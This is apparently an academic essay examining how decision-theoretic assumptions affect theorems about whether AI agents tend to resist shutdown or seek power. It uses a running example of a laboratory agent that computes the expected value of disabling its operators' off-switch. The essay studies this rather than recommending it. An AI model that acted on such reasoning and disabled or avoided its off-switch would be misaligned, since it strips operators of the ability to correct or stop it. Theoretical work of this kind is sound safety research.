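The table leaves out a fourth possibility, that the operators would stop the agent only if it disabled the switch. The original chances of 0.05 and 0.6 don't determine how probable this is. If we treat the results of the two acts as independent, the new column has a probability of 0.02 and the others become 0.03, 0.57 and 0.38. The expected utility of each act stays the same. The agent couldn't check these four probabilities by observation, because each night it sees the result of only one act.

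The number of such columns also grows quickly, up to $n^m$ for $m$ acts with $n$ possible results each. Ten acts with ten results each can require ten billion columns. An agent that makes a yes-or-no choice on each of ten nights has 1,024 plans. If each plan can end in two ways, the number of columns has 309 digits, and Savage's agent must rank every function from those columns to consequences. Jeffrey's formula requires neither these columns nor this ranking, because it weights each result by its probability given the act. Broome notes that it also lets the agent keep its actual beliefs about causes, whereas setting up a gamble means altering causal relations.

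A further difficulty is that there may be no fact about what would have happened. If nobody tosses a coin, it may be neither true nor false that it would have landed heads. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, deals with this by letting each state $K$ specify only the chances of the consequences $C$ under each act:

$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\sum_j P(C_j\mid A\wedge K_i)\,u(C_j\wedge A\wedge K_i)$$

In the laboratory, the agent might assign a probability of 0.1 to the operators having a working power cut-off. If it disables the switch, its chance of being stopped is 0.5 if they have one and zero if they don't. If it leaves the switch alone, the chance is 0.6 in both cases. Two states are then enough, and disabling the switch has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, as before.

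### Newcomb's problem

An act can also be evidence about a state it does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

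| Payoff in dollars | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The evidential rule uses the conditional probabilities $P(S\mid A)=P(S\wedge A)/P(A)$. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time for each choice, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Taking one box has the higher value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

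Under the causal rule, the opaque box is equally likely to be full whichever act the agent chooses, because the choice cannot change what is in the box. Taking both boxes is therefore better by $1,000, however likely the box is to be full. The rules agree about the off-switch because disabling it prevents some stoppages.

Defenders of taking one box point out that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality, though they can accept that developing a disposition to take one box is rational before the predictor examines the agent. Ellery Eells argues that the evidential rule also favours taking both boxes. On his account, the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the prediction, so once the agent has reflected on them, its choice provides no further evidence about the opaque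 box's contents.

State-act independence therefore has a causal and an evidential meaning, and in Newcomb's problem the contents of the box are independent of the act only in the causal sense. A causal decision theorist can use the table above as it stands. An evidential decision theorist can use Savage's framework too, as Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, shows, by changing the columns to "prediction accurate" and "prediction inaccurate":

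| Payoff in dollars | Prediction accurate (0.9) | Prediction inaccurate (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Each of these columns has the same probability whichever act is chosen, and the expected payoffs are again $900,000 and $101,000. So in a problem like this, whoever chooses the columns has in effect chosen between the two rules.

### Results that hold under both rules

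Gallow's one-off results don't require this choice. His model gives each act $A$ its own probability function over worlds, $P_A$, and the proofs don't depend on where that function comes from. The results about grand-world decisions also require that supposing $A$ makes it certain that the agent does $A$, which is true under both rules. Gallow adds that functional decision theory, a more recent rival to both, has the same form.

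The evidential and causal rules can still give different numbers within the same theorem. In the laboratory example where the operators had tested copies of the agent, the probability of a press if the agent leaves the switch alone was 0.1 on the evidential reading and 0.3 on the causal one. The evidential agent is therefore less uncertain than the causal agent about what will happen if it leaves the switch alone. In the grand-world decision with one job, where the agent can also shut itself down, leaving the switch alone is best with probability 0.324 for a random evidential agent and 0.310 for a random causal one.

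Markov decision processes don't need Savage's assumption either, because the transition probability, which is the probability of moving to a given environment state, can depend on the action. The laboratory only has to specify that the probability of moving to "stopped" is 0.05 after disabling the switch and 0.6 after leaving it alone, not what would have happened under the other action.

But the transition probabilities themselves must not depend on the agent's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), a paper on environments that violate this condition, cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about agents that learn a value for each action. In such environments, these agents can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best once the agent assumes it is following that policy. They may therefore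 never reach the optimal policy.

Suppose that in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box 99 per cent of the time, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same frequency but independently of each choice. The agent averages $990,000 when it takes one box and $991,000 when it takes both, so it learns to take both more often. As it does so, the predictor fills the box less often, and the agent ends up with about $1,000 a round.

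Turner and colleagues' theorem about shutdown seems to hold despite this problem if the agent compares whole policies. The proof swaps rewards between two sets of possible futures, and this works whether or not a predictor helped to produce them. The theorem does not automatically apply to an agent that learns action values, since that agent may settle on a policy that isn't optimal.

### When free information does harm

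In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never does worse in expectation by looking at free information before it chooses. (Skyrms found that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s.) Suppose the laboratory agent can learn which column of the repaired table it is in by reading the operators' orders for the night. It then disables the switch in the middle column and leaves it alone in the other two. Its expected utility rises from 8.5 to 0.05 × 0 + 0.55 × 9 + 0.40 × 10 = 8.95.

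In general, if the agent may learn any one of the results $e_1,\dots,e_n$,

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\max_A EU(A\mid e_k)\ \ge\ \max_A\sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(A\mid e_k)$$

The agent can choose a different act for each result on the left, but must choose one act for all of them on the right. The fourth column made no difference to the original choice, but here, if it has a probability of 0.02, the orders are worth 0.63 instead of 0.45.

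The proof assumes that looking does not change what the agent is looking at. Skyrms's example of a violation is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act.

Tarsney argues that we should expect agents to seek information, based on the closely related point that free information never removes a lottery. Acquiring information leads to a chance node, and each branch offers the same acts as before. Each act, averaged over the branches, must yield the same lottery as it would have without the information.

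Gallow's "Pay for Ignorance" violates this averaging condition. An agent that wants only paperclips can give up 90 of them at stage 1 and one at stage 2. An infallible predictor has analysed the agent's program and has already awarded the agent 100 paperclips if it is going to give one up at stage 2. The agent learns the prediction before stage 2 unless it gives up the 90 paperclips.

| Paperclips at the end | Predicted to pay at stage 2 | Predicted not to pay at stage 2 |
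|---|---|---|
| Pay 90, then pay 1 | 9 | −91 |
| Pay 90, then pay nothing | 10 | −90 |
| Pay nothing, then pay 1 | 99 | −1 |
| Pay nothing at either stage | 100 | 0 |

Suppose the agent follows the evidential rule. If it doesn't know the prediction at stage 2, it gives up the single paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it has received the 100. If it does know the prediction, giving up the paperclip provides no new evidence, so the agent keeps it. A sophisticated chooser foresees this at stage 1. If it keeps the 90, it will learn the prediction, refuse to give up the single paperclip at stage 2 and end up with nothing, since the predictor will have foreseen the refusal. If it gives up the 90, it will also give up the single paperclip at stage 2 and end up with 9. It therefore gives up 90 paperclips to avoid free information. A resolute chooser plans to give up only the single paperclip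 at stage 2, sticks to the plan and ends up with 99.

Tarsney's condition fails because the probability of what the agent will learn depends on what it is going to do afterwards. No fixed chance $c$ of learning that it was predicted to pay makes each act worth the same with the information as without it. Without the information, and before subtracting the 90, paying at stage 2 yields 99 and not paying yields 0. With the information, always paying yields an average of $99c-(1-c)$, which equals 99 only if $c=1$, and never paying yields $100c$, which equals 0 only if $c=0$.

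The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability $r$ whichever choice the agent makes, the agent would give up to $200r-101$ paperclips to stay ignorant. That is 79 paperclips if the predictor is 90 per cent accurate, and more than 90 if it is over 95.5 per cent accurate.

With these payoffs, it matters whether the agent follows the evidential rule. An agent that follows the causal rule never pays at stage 2, whether or not it knows the prediction, so it has no reason to pay to avoid learning it. Gallow remarks that the agent's following the evidential rule doesn't matter, which may be true of his general point about planning.

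Other examples do cause trouble for the causal rule. In one from Schwarz, an agent can look out of a window to see whether it is raining before choosing a black box or a white one. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, for an expected $1. If it looks, it will become confident that the predictor expected it to look and will take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by its current estimate. The agent therefore prefers not to look.

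Skyrms argues that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory but holds for causal decision theory in its most general form. The proof assumes that the agent learns only the result of the experiment. In the window example, the agent also learns that it performed the experiment, and learning this changes its mind about the boxes. The theorem holds if we rule out such cases, but then we can't use it to work out what an agent will do when someone has predicted whether it will look.

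Information can also mislead an agent when nobody has made a prediction. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes a clock with 60 unmarked positions, which the agent can read only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, the agent learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the agent will pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is even, and it will lose. The same thing happens at every position, so the agent would do better not to look. The example depends on the disputed claim that an agent can learn something through perception without knowing exactly what it has learned.

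Ahmed and Salow conclude that an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and should look first only when looking is a way to do that. This fits "Pay for Ignorance", where the evidential agent refuses to pay at stage 2 whichever prediction it learns. It also suggests the narrower claim that AI agents will tend to seek information they can use, provided no prediction of their choices affects what they stand to gain.

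### Predicting one's own choice

Spohn and Levi object to giving an agent probabilities for the acts it is considering. Predictors make this position harder to maintain. If an agent trusts a predictor completely and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the predictor predicted "both boxes", the agent has in effect given the same probability to taking both boxes.

These probabilities can also affect which act is best under the causal rule. In an example from Skyrms, a demon predicts which of two boxes an agent will take and puts money in the other one, $1,000 if that is box A and $1,100 if it is box B. Suppose the demon is always right and the agent thinks it will take A with probability $a$. By the causal rule, A is worth $1000(1-a)$ and B is worth $1100a$, so the more likely the agent thinks it is to take one box, the more the other is worth. Both are worth about $524 when $a$ is about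 0.48.

Skyrms suggests that deliberation should move gradually towards whichever act currently looks better, taking account of new information. However, it can be better to choose at once if the agent might never reach a decision. For results about random agents, $P_A$ may therefore change while the agent is deliberating. Gallow's propositions apply to whatever $P_A$ the agent finally uses, but they don't determine when it should stop deliberating.

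### What counts as an option

The formal results also take the list of acts as given. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that it is surprisingly hard to say what belongs on that list. Suppose you are looking at a berry that could be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry. "I eat a blueberry" can't be one of your options, even if the berry is a blueberry, because its expected utility would leave out the risk of poisoning. "I eat something" is too vague, since it doesn't distinguish eating the berry from eating the cracker in your bag.

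In the laboratory, "I disable the switch" is a suitable option only if the agent is certain it would succeed, because this description leaves out the possibility of failure. We could replace it with "I try to disable the switch" or "I decide to disable it", but Schwarz points out that an agent can also be unsure about its own decisions. These descriptions may also be too coarse. An experienced marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways of holding a rifle and couldn't describe most of them.

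Schwarz's solution starts from a robot whose decisions produce motor commands. Each command gets its own label in the robot's probability function, and the label describes nothing in the world. The robot might learn from experience that one label makes moving left 80 per cent likely, and revise that figure if the floor turns out to be slippery. Schwarz proposes modelling all rational agents this way, much as AI researchers already do with transition models. This seems a good solution for artificial agents whose designers can list the commands, but it is harder to apply to a system whose internal states nobody can sort into separate decisions.

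It also affects grand-world decisions. Suppose the command to disable the switch fails one time in five, and a failure leaves everything as if the agent had not tried. The same ordinary world can then result from either command, so the decision is a small-world one even though the worlds record the condition of the switch. Adding the labels to the worlds would make it a grand-world decision again. But Schwarz assumes that agents don't value the labels for their own sake, whereas under Gallow's random utilities, two worlds that differed only in their labels would have completely unrelated utilities.

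### An agent inside its environment

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, contrasts two agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy is part of her environment. Her action is a fact about that environment, and she will take only one, so it is unclear which function she should maximise.

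The survey's main example is an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what would follow from each act. If it proves the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", it takes the $5. If it finds no such proof, it takes the $10. Suppose the statement is provable. The agent will find the proof and take the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, whenever we can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, we can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds the proof, given enough time, and takes the $5.

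The evidential rule has a simpler version of the problem, since an agent that is certain it won't do something can't evaluate doing it. The remedy mentioned earlier, giving every act a small positive probability, doesn't guarantee sensible answers. Suppose an agent is almost certain it will take the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Going right is then evidence of damage, so it looks terrible to the agent even if the right path is better. An agent could learn what the right path is like by deliberately taking it now and then, but only if it faces similar choices often enough and can tolerate the mistakes.

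The causal rule handles the cosmic ray case better, because the agent can ask what would happen if it went right with its circuits intact. The rule doesn't obviously help an agent that can prove what it will do. To consider any other act, that agent has to reason about something logically impossible, which most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover.

Even the evidential rule can be unclear when an agent that is part of its environment makes a series of choices. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) identifies two natural ways to extend the evidential rule, but only one for the causal rule. The two evidential extensions differ in whether the agent treats its next action or its whole policy as evidence.

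The results about random agents all assume that these problems have been solved. Gallow assumes a $P_A$ for every act, Tarsney assumes a tree, and Turner and colleagues assume transition probabilities. These assumptions are reasonable for an agent that plans with an explicit model of what each command does, since we can take the probabilities from its model. But when an agent works out the consequences of its acts by reasoning about its own program, we can't predict its choice from its randomly drawn desires alone, as with the agent that wants only money but takes the $5 instead of the $10.

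## What depends on the model being finite

The main results about random agents also assume a finite model. Turner and colleagues use finitely many environment states, Gallow uses finitely many worlds, and Tarsney uses finitely many outcomes and decision trees with finitely many nodes. Turner and colleagues expect their key conclusions to generalise. But a model becomes infinite as soon as the agent can run without a time limit or choose any value in a continuous range. Some of the proofs then need only small repairs, while others lose an assumption they rely on heavily.

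### Counting permutations

The theorem about shutdown compares how many permutations of a set of rewards favour staying on with how many favour shutdown. Suppose half of the states have a reward of 1 and half have 0, and the agent can end up off, cataloguing or translating. Shutdown is strictly better if "off" gets a 1 and both jobs get a 0. Staying on is strictly better if "off" gets a 0 and at least one job gets a 1. With four states, one of which the agent can't reach, one assignment favours shutdown and three favour staying on. The ratio is still three to one with four thousand states. But if infinitely many states have each reward, infinitely many assignments favour each option, and we can pair the two collections one to one, so the count is a tie.

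The swap of "off" and "cataloguing" still works, so we only need another way to measure the two collections. We can use a probability distribution if it is exchangeable, meaning that swapping the rewards of any two states leaves the probabilities unchanged. The swap then turns the reward functions that favour shutdown into an equally probable set that favours staying on. For example, if a fair coin decides each reward, staying on is strictly better with probability 3/8 and shutdown with probability 1/8.

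Exchangeability is a stronger assumption in an infinite model than in a finite one. Tarsney's "hard to please" agent values only one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be that one. With infinitely many outcomes, such an agent is impossible in ordinary probability theory, because infinitely many copies of the same number can't add up to 1. By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable distribution over an infinite sequence of utilities amounts to picking a distribution at random and then drawing each utility independently from it. That is close to the independence assumption Tarsney wanted to avoid.

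An infinite model may also have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent can choose among infinitely many jobs whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With probability 1, some job is better than being off, but for every job there is a better one, so no policy of staying on is optimal. We can still compare the options by the least upper bounds of the values they offer. But if the values come from a bell curve, they have no upper bound and POWER is infinite. Turner and colleagues avoid this by defining POWER only for bounded rewards.

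The theorem about long-run average reward is harder to repair because it relies on counting the final states where an agent can end up. An agent that never stops acting and keeps a complete log of its actions needs infinitely many states and never visits any of them twice, so there are no final states to count.

### When there is no best world

In Gallow's Certain and Uncertain Acts, no desires make the uncertain act strictly better than all the certain acts, because with finitely many worlds there is always a best world.

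Whether that remains true with infinitely many worlds depends on whether probabilities are countably additive. Under this usual rule, the probability that one of a sequence of incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the sequence is infinite. The uncertain act is then still a weighted average of the certain ones and can't beat them all. But Savage's theory guarantees the rule only for finitely many events. Wakker's *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (1993) points out that when every set of states counts as an event, as in Savage's main text, countable additivity is impossible if we accept the continuum hypothesis, an optional axiom of set theory.

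Without countable additivity, an agent can be sure that the uncertain act will lead to one of the worlds 1, 2, 3 and so on while giving each of them probability zero. Suppose world $n$ is worth $1-1/n$. For any number below 1, the agent is sure that the uncertain act will lead to a world worth more than that number, so the act has an expected utility of 1. Every certain act is worth less than 1, so the uncertain act has a higher expected utility than any of them. It also has the same expected utility as a guaranteed 1, although it is bound to yield less.

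With countable additivity, Gallow's other results mostly still hold, but expected utilities may not converge. Suppose world $n$ has probability $1/2^n$ and is worth about $2^n$ or about $-2^n$, with equal probability. Gallow's conditions allow this, since they don't require every world's utility to have the same spread. Each world then adds about 1 to the expected utility or subtracts about 1, so the sum doesn't converge. Bounded utilities rule this out, and so does using the same bell curve for every world. In either case, we can still prove by reflection that any two acts are evenly matched. The minimum probability for each act still holds if there are finitely many acts, but it shrinks towards zero as their number grows.

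### Lotteries over infinitely many outcomes

With finitely many outcomes, utilities are bounded. In a finite tree, the set of available lotteries is also closed, meaning it includes its boundary. Tarsney uses both facts, and he needs the second to ensure that each subtree has a best lottery.

Suppose one branch lets the agent name any positive whole number $n$, after which the agent is off with probability $1/n$ and the samples are catalogued otherwise. Another branch offers all of these options and certain cataloguing as well. The second set includes the first, but the agent can get as close to certainty as it likes on either branch. Every agent is therefore indifferent between them if we compare least upper bounds, so inclusion is no longer strictly convergent. We can fix this by adding the missing boundary to each set before comparing them, which makes these two sets identical.

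With infinitely many outcomes, no lottery is interior, because every lottery gives some outcomes arbitrarily small probabilities and so can't be shifted by the same fixed amount in every direction. The proof still works under a weaker condition. If the best lottery on the smaller branch gives every outcome some probability, and the larger branch lets the agent move a little of that probability from any outcome to any other, then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the larger branch.

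Relabelling can even make a branch give more power than itself. If the outcomes are numbered with all the integers, a branch could offer every lottery over the outcomes 0, 1, 2 and so on. Relabelling each outcome $n$ as $n+1$ turns this set into a proper subset of itself, so by permuted inclusion the branch gives more power than itself. Tarsney's proof for permuted interiority excludes such cases because relabelling preserves volume, so a relabelled closed set can't fit inside the interior of the original. In an infinite model, we can exclude them by allowing only relabellings that move finitely many outcomes. Repeating such a relabelling eventually restores the original labels, so it can't turn a set into a proper subset of itself.

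Tarsney also uses volume to state the assumption that no utility function is ruled out in advance, but ordinary volume has no counterpart in infinitely many dimensions. We could instead assume that, for any finite set of outcomes and any small range chosen for each one's utility, there is a positive probability that all of those utilities fall in their ranges. This is enough for the proof about inclusion if utilities are bounded and the same finite set of outcomes has nearly all the probability in every available lottery. The remaining outcomes are then too improbable to change the agent's choice.

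Many of these repairs assume bounded utilities. The usual reason is the St. Petersburg gamble, which has a $1/2^n$ chance of yielding an outcome worth $2^n$, for every $n$, and therefore has infinite expected utility. Broome explains that this reason doesn't apply to Jeffrey's theory, because its agent doesn't attach arbitrary probabilities to outcomes. A utility function that is unbounded in only one direction can also have a bounded equivalent in Jeffrey's theory. For example, we can turn desirabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, apart from a change of unit, if we also raise the probabilities of the more desirable propositions. So whether such an agent's utilities are bounded depends partly on how we describe the agent.

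### A preference that no finite history settles

When rewards are discounted, we can approximate an infinite model with a large enough finite one. At $\gamma=0.9$, rewards after the first hundred steps have less than 0.003 per cent of the total weight, so an agent that ignores them loses almost nothing.

Cutting histories off at a finite horizon doesn't work for the agent in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, which gets 10 if it ever pushes a button and −10 if it never does. However long the horizon, two histories can be identical up to that point and still differ in value by 20, because the agent pushes the button on the next day in one and never in the other.

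Now suppose waiting has a small benefit, so that pushing the button on day $n$ is worth $11-1/n$. If the model ends after $N$ days, the best plan is to push on day $N$. As $N$ grows, these plans approach never pushing, which is the worst plan. The infinite model has no best plan, since it is always better to push a day later. Demski notes that an agent with something to gain by waiting could put off the push forever, while coherently believing each day that it would eventually push.

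Some preferences about off-switches have a similar structure. Suppose an agent wants its operators to have a working switch on every future day. A single failure would show that this preference hasn't been satisfied, but no finite number of days without a failure would be enough to show that it has. In a model that ends after 100 days, the agent has no reason to keep the switch working on day 101.

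### How finely to divide the worlds

A finite model also has a grain, which is how finely it divides the possibilities. Suppose the agent can catalogue the samples, translate papers or shut itself down, and each act leads to one result for certain. If the utilities of the three results are independent draws from the same bell curve, each act is best with probability 1/3. Suppose also that a coin toss decides which of two identical trays the catalogued samples end up in. If the modeller adds the tray to the description, cataloguing leads to two equally likely worlds with independently drawn utilities. The probability that cataloguing is best then falls to 0.30, although only the description has changed.

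The bias towards leaving less to chance depends on how finely the model divides worlds. Splitting a world of probability $p$ into $k$ equally likely worlds replaces $p^2$ with $k(p/k)^2=p^2/k$ in the sum of squared probabilities. Doing this to every world an act can lead to therefore divides the variance of the act's expected utility by $k$.

If the agent can choose the tray, the same extra detail has the opposite effect. Each tray gives the agent another act to choose from, and with $k$ trays the probability that the best act is a way of cataloguing is $k/(k+2)$.

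| Number of trays | Chance picks the tray, independent utilities | Chance picks the tray, correlation of 0.9 | The agent picks the tray, independent utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.331 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.329 | 0.833 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.329 | 0.980 |

Splitting the results of all three acts equally restores the probability of 1/3 for each, but it also brings their expected utilities closer together, so tiny considerations decide which act is best. Suppose two acts have certain results, and every agent slightly dislikes performing the first, which lowers its expected utility by a twentieth of the standard deviation of a world's utility. The first act is still better with probability 0.486. If we split each result into 10,000 equally likely worlds and keep the same reduction, that probability drops to about 0.0002. We could compensate by making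 the utilities of the smaller worlds vary more, but if the splitting continues, those utilities will eventually exceed any bound.

Some results don't depend on the grain. If an act's worlds have independent utilities that are symmetric about the same mean, so do the larger worlds we get by merging them. In a grand-world decision, Gallow's finding that any two acts are evenly matched therefore holds at every grain, as does his minimum probability for each act. The bias towards leaving less to chance depends on the grain because it requires the same bell curve for every world. If that is true when we distinguish two trays, it is false when we don't, since "catalogued" then has half the variance of "off". Permutation symmetry also depends on the grain, so if we are equally ignorant about all fine outcomes, we usually aren't equally ignorant about all coarse ones.

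One reply is that real goals depend on only a few features of the world, so the utilities of worlds that differ only in the tray would be correlated. With a correlation of $r$, splitting multiplies the variance by $r+(1-r)/k$, which never falls below $r$. When $r$ is 0.9, the probability hardly changes however many trays there are, as the table shows. This reply seems right, but it requires us to say which worlds the agent regards as similar.

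Another reply is that one grain is privileged. Gallow's worlds are the ways things could be for all the agent is in a position to know, which suggests using the distinctions the agent can draw. A machine with finite memory can draw only finitely many, so perhaps we never need an infinite model. But a memory of a million bits has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, and independent utilities can average out with far fewer worlds than that. Being able to tell two worlds apart also gives an agent no reason to value them differently.

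How finely we distinguish outcomes also matters for absolute power. Tarsney grants that absolute power is arguably impossible if we distinguish them finely enough, so his argument relies on nearly absolute power. But an agent that could ensure that the samples get catalogued still couldn't control where every molecule of air in the laboratory ends up. If outcomes include those details, the agent can't bring about any particular outcome with near certainty. For the argument to apply, the outcomes must leave out details that the agent can't control, which is reasonable only if the agent doesn't care about those details.

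### Theorems that need endless division

The representation theorems of Savage and Bolker require that the agent can always divide its possibilities further. In Savage's theory, this requirement comes from P6, the axiom about changes to very improbable events. The table with three columns violates P6. Leaving the switch alone scored 0.65 and disabling it scored 0.6, but disabling it would score 0.72 if it yielded "finished, switch intact" in the column for an early press, which would reverse the preference. That column is too probable, and the table has no smaller events to divide it into. Adding the results of some coin tosses would divide it finely enough for this preference, but a closer preference would need more tosses, so no finite number is enough.

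Savage's result needs infinitely many states, but Wakker shows that countably many can be enough, such as the fractions between 0 and 1. He also shows that being able to divide events endlessly isn't sufficient. In one of his examples, a number between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/2 with probability 2/3 and is otherwise uniformly distributed. The events are finite combinations of intervals, so we can keep shrinking an interval around 1/2 without ever isolating the number itself. Raising the 2/3 to 3/4 leaves the ranking of all events by probability unchanged. Two probability functions on an infinite domain can therefore rank all propositions alike and still differ, contrary to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, unless a further condition holds. P6 is one such condition, and the example violates it because the piece containing 1/2 is too probable however we divide the interval from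 0 to 1.

In a finite table, such rankings determine even less about the agent's probabilities. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for the laboratory's three columns rank every combination of columns in the same order as 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 do. Jeffrey's theory has the same difficulty. If the only worlds are "catalogued" and "off", the agent can rank just those two and their disjunction. When it prefers cataloguing, the averaging axiom places the disjunction between the two whatever the probabilities are, so we can infer nothing about them from the ranking.

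Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem works even with only three outcomes because the agent ranks every lottery over them, and there are infinitely many lotteries. This suits Tarsney's model, where trees can contain chance events of any probability. Gallow's model has finitely many worlds and a fixed list of acts, so neither Savage's theorem nor Bolker's would supply its utilities. He assumes the utilities and probabilities directly. This is legitimate, but his results then apply only to agents we already have reason to describe with such utilities and probabilities.

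Several authors have looked for versions of Savage's theorem that allow finitely many states. *A Note on Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States* (Hens 1992) replaces P6 with a continuity condition on consequences and assumes smooth preferences. *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states* (Gul 1992) relies on continuity and an analogue of the independence axiom. Such continuity is useful if consequences can vary by degrees, as amounts of money do, because we can then adjust a prize instead of dividing an event, as Savage does. It is less useful if the only consequences are "catalogued", "translated" and "off".

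Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, weaken P6 instead. They require that there is no infinite sequence of mutually exclusive, equally likely events, each with positive probability. They also require solvability, which means that if improving an act's consequence throughout an event would take the act from worse than a rival to better, then improving it on some part of the event would make the two acts equally good. A finite table satisfies both conditions if its columns are equally likely and the agent distinguishes only a good prize and a bad one, because improving one column at a time passes through every value an act can have.

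Adding a middling prize breaks solvability in any finite table. Suppose one act always gives the bad prize, and another gives the middling prize in a single column and the bad prize elsewhere. Upgrading the first act to the good prize in that column makes it better than the second, and leaving it unchanged makes it worse. Solvability requires an upgrade that makes the two acts equally good, but the column can't be partly upgraded. Abdellaoui and Wakker discuss extensions to more prizes, but they note that without a condition like solvability the axioms become much more complicated and may have to include infinite sequences of cancellation conditions.

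*A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility* starts from a finite set of alternatives and still measures utility up to a choice of zero and unit. It leaves out options whose result is certain, in case people like or dislike gambling for its own sake. That exclusion would be awkward in the laboratory, where the result of disabling the switch is certain. Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem about language also works with finitely many acts, but it doesn't determine the agent's beliefs.

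Jeffrey's framework therefore makes it difficult to both derive an agent's utilities from its preferences and draw them at random. Bolker's theorem requires propositions that the agent can divide forever, so there are no smallest worlds to assign independent utilities to. The more finely we divide the propositions before assigning independent, bounded utilities, the closer together the values of the acts become, and in the limit they are equal. To avoid this, we have to assume that the agent values similar propositions similarly, as in the reply about features, and say which propositions count as similar.

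## What representation theorems do and do not establish

Gallow and Tarsney assume that the agent has probabilities and utilities and maximises expected utility. Some writers on AI risk defend this assumption. They argue that a capable agent that chose in any other way would keep losing things it wants, so training and competition will produce expected-utility maximisers. Representation theorems provide the last step of that argument.

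### The argument from exploitation

Suppose an agent prefers translating to cataloguing, filing to translating, and cataloguing to filing, each strongly enough to pay a cent to switch. It starts with cataloguing, pays to translate, pays again to file, and pays a third time to go back to cataloguing. It is now three cents poorer and has gained nothing. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. The general argument has four steps:

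1. If an agent violates an axiom of expected utility theory, someone can offer it trades, all known to it in advance, that leave it worse off by its own standards.
2. Training and competition will remove this weakness from highly capable agents.
3. Such agents therefore satisfy the axioms, so by a representation theorem they act as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function.
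4. Agents that do this tend to protect themselves and gather resources.

People often present the first step as a theorem. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examines the results they cite and finds that none of them establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker show what follows if preferences obey the axioms, and they don't concern losses. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but these come from betting on beliefs that break the laws of probability, so the theorems constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated, meaning that no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that are all above zero. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

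Such a result can take a lot for granted, as an example shows. Suppose act A is worth 3 to the agent in one circumstance and 0 in another, act B is worth 0 and 3, and act C is worth 1 in both. Neither A nor B dominates C, yet C never maximises expected utility, because A or B has an expected utility of at least 1.5 whatever the probabilities are. Tossing a coin between A and B averages 1.5 in each circumstance, but this is better than C only for an agent that already values a coin toss at its average. *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a precise statement of the general claim that any strategy other than maximising expected utility could be strictly improved, and proves it false.

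In the discussion of Thornley's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price, which may be negative, for switching from any world to any other, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, then it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Otherwise the three switches would form a money pump. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles. The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives every switch a price. By the end, the two agree on the mathematics but not on whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

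The first step therefore needs a separate argument for each axiom. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book offers one for each, but the philosopher Adam Bales notes that violating continuity doesn't guarantee a loss. Imagine an agent that prefers cataloguing to being off, and being off to injuring someone, but would rather be off than catalogue with any risk of injury, however small. This agent violates continuity. It would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of injury, and would pay the same for a risk a thousand times smaller. These payments may be unwise, but they aren't certain to leave the agent worse off. Bales suggests that we might keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. This is reasonable for many purposes, although it excludes agents with absolute prohibitions, which developers might well want to build.

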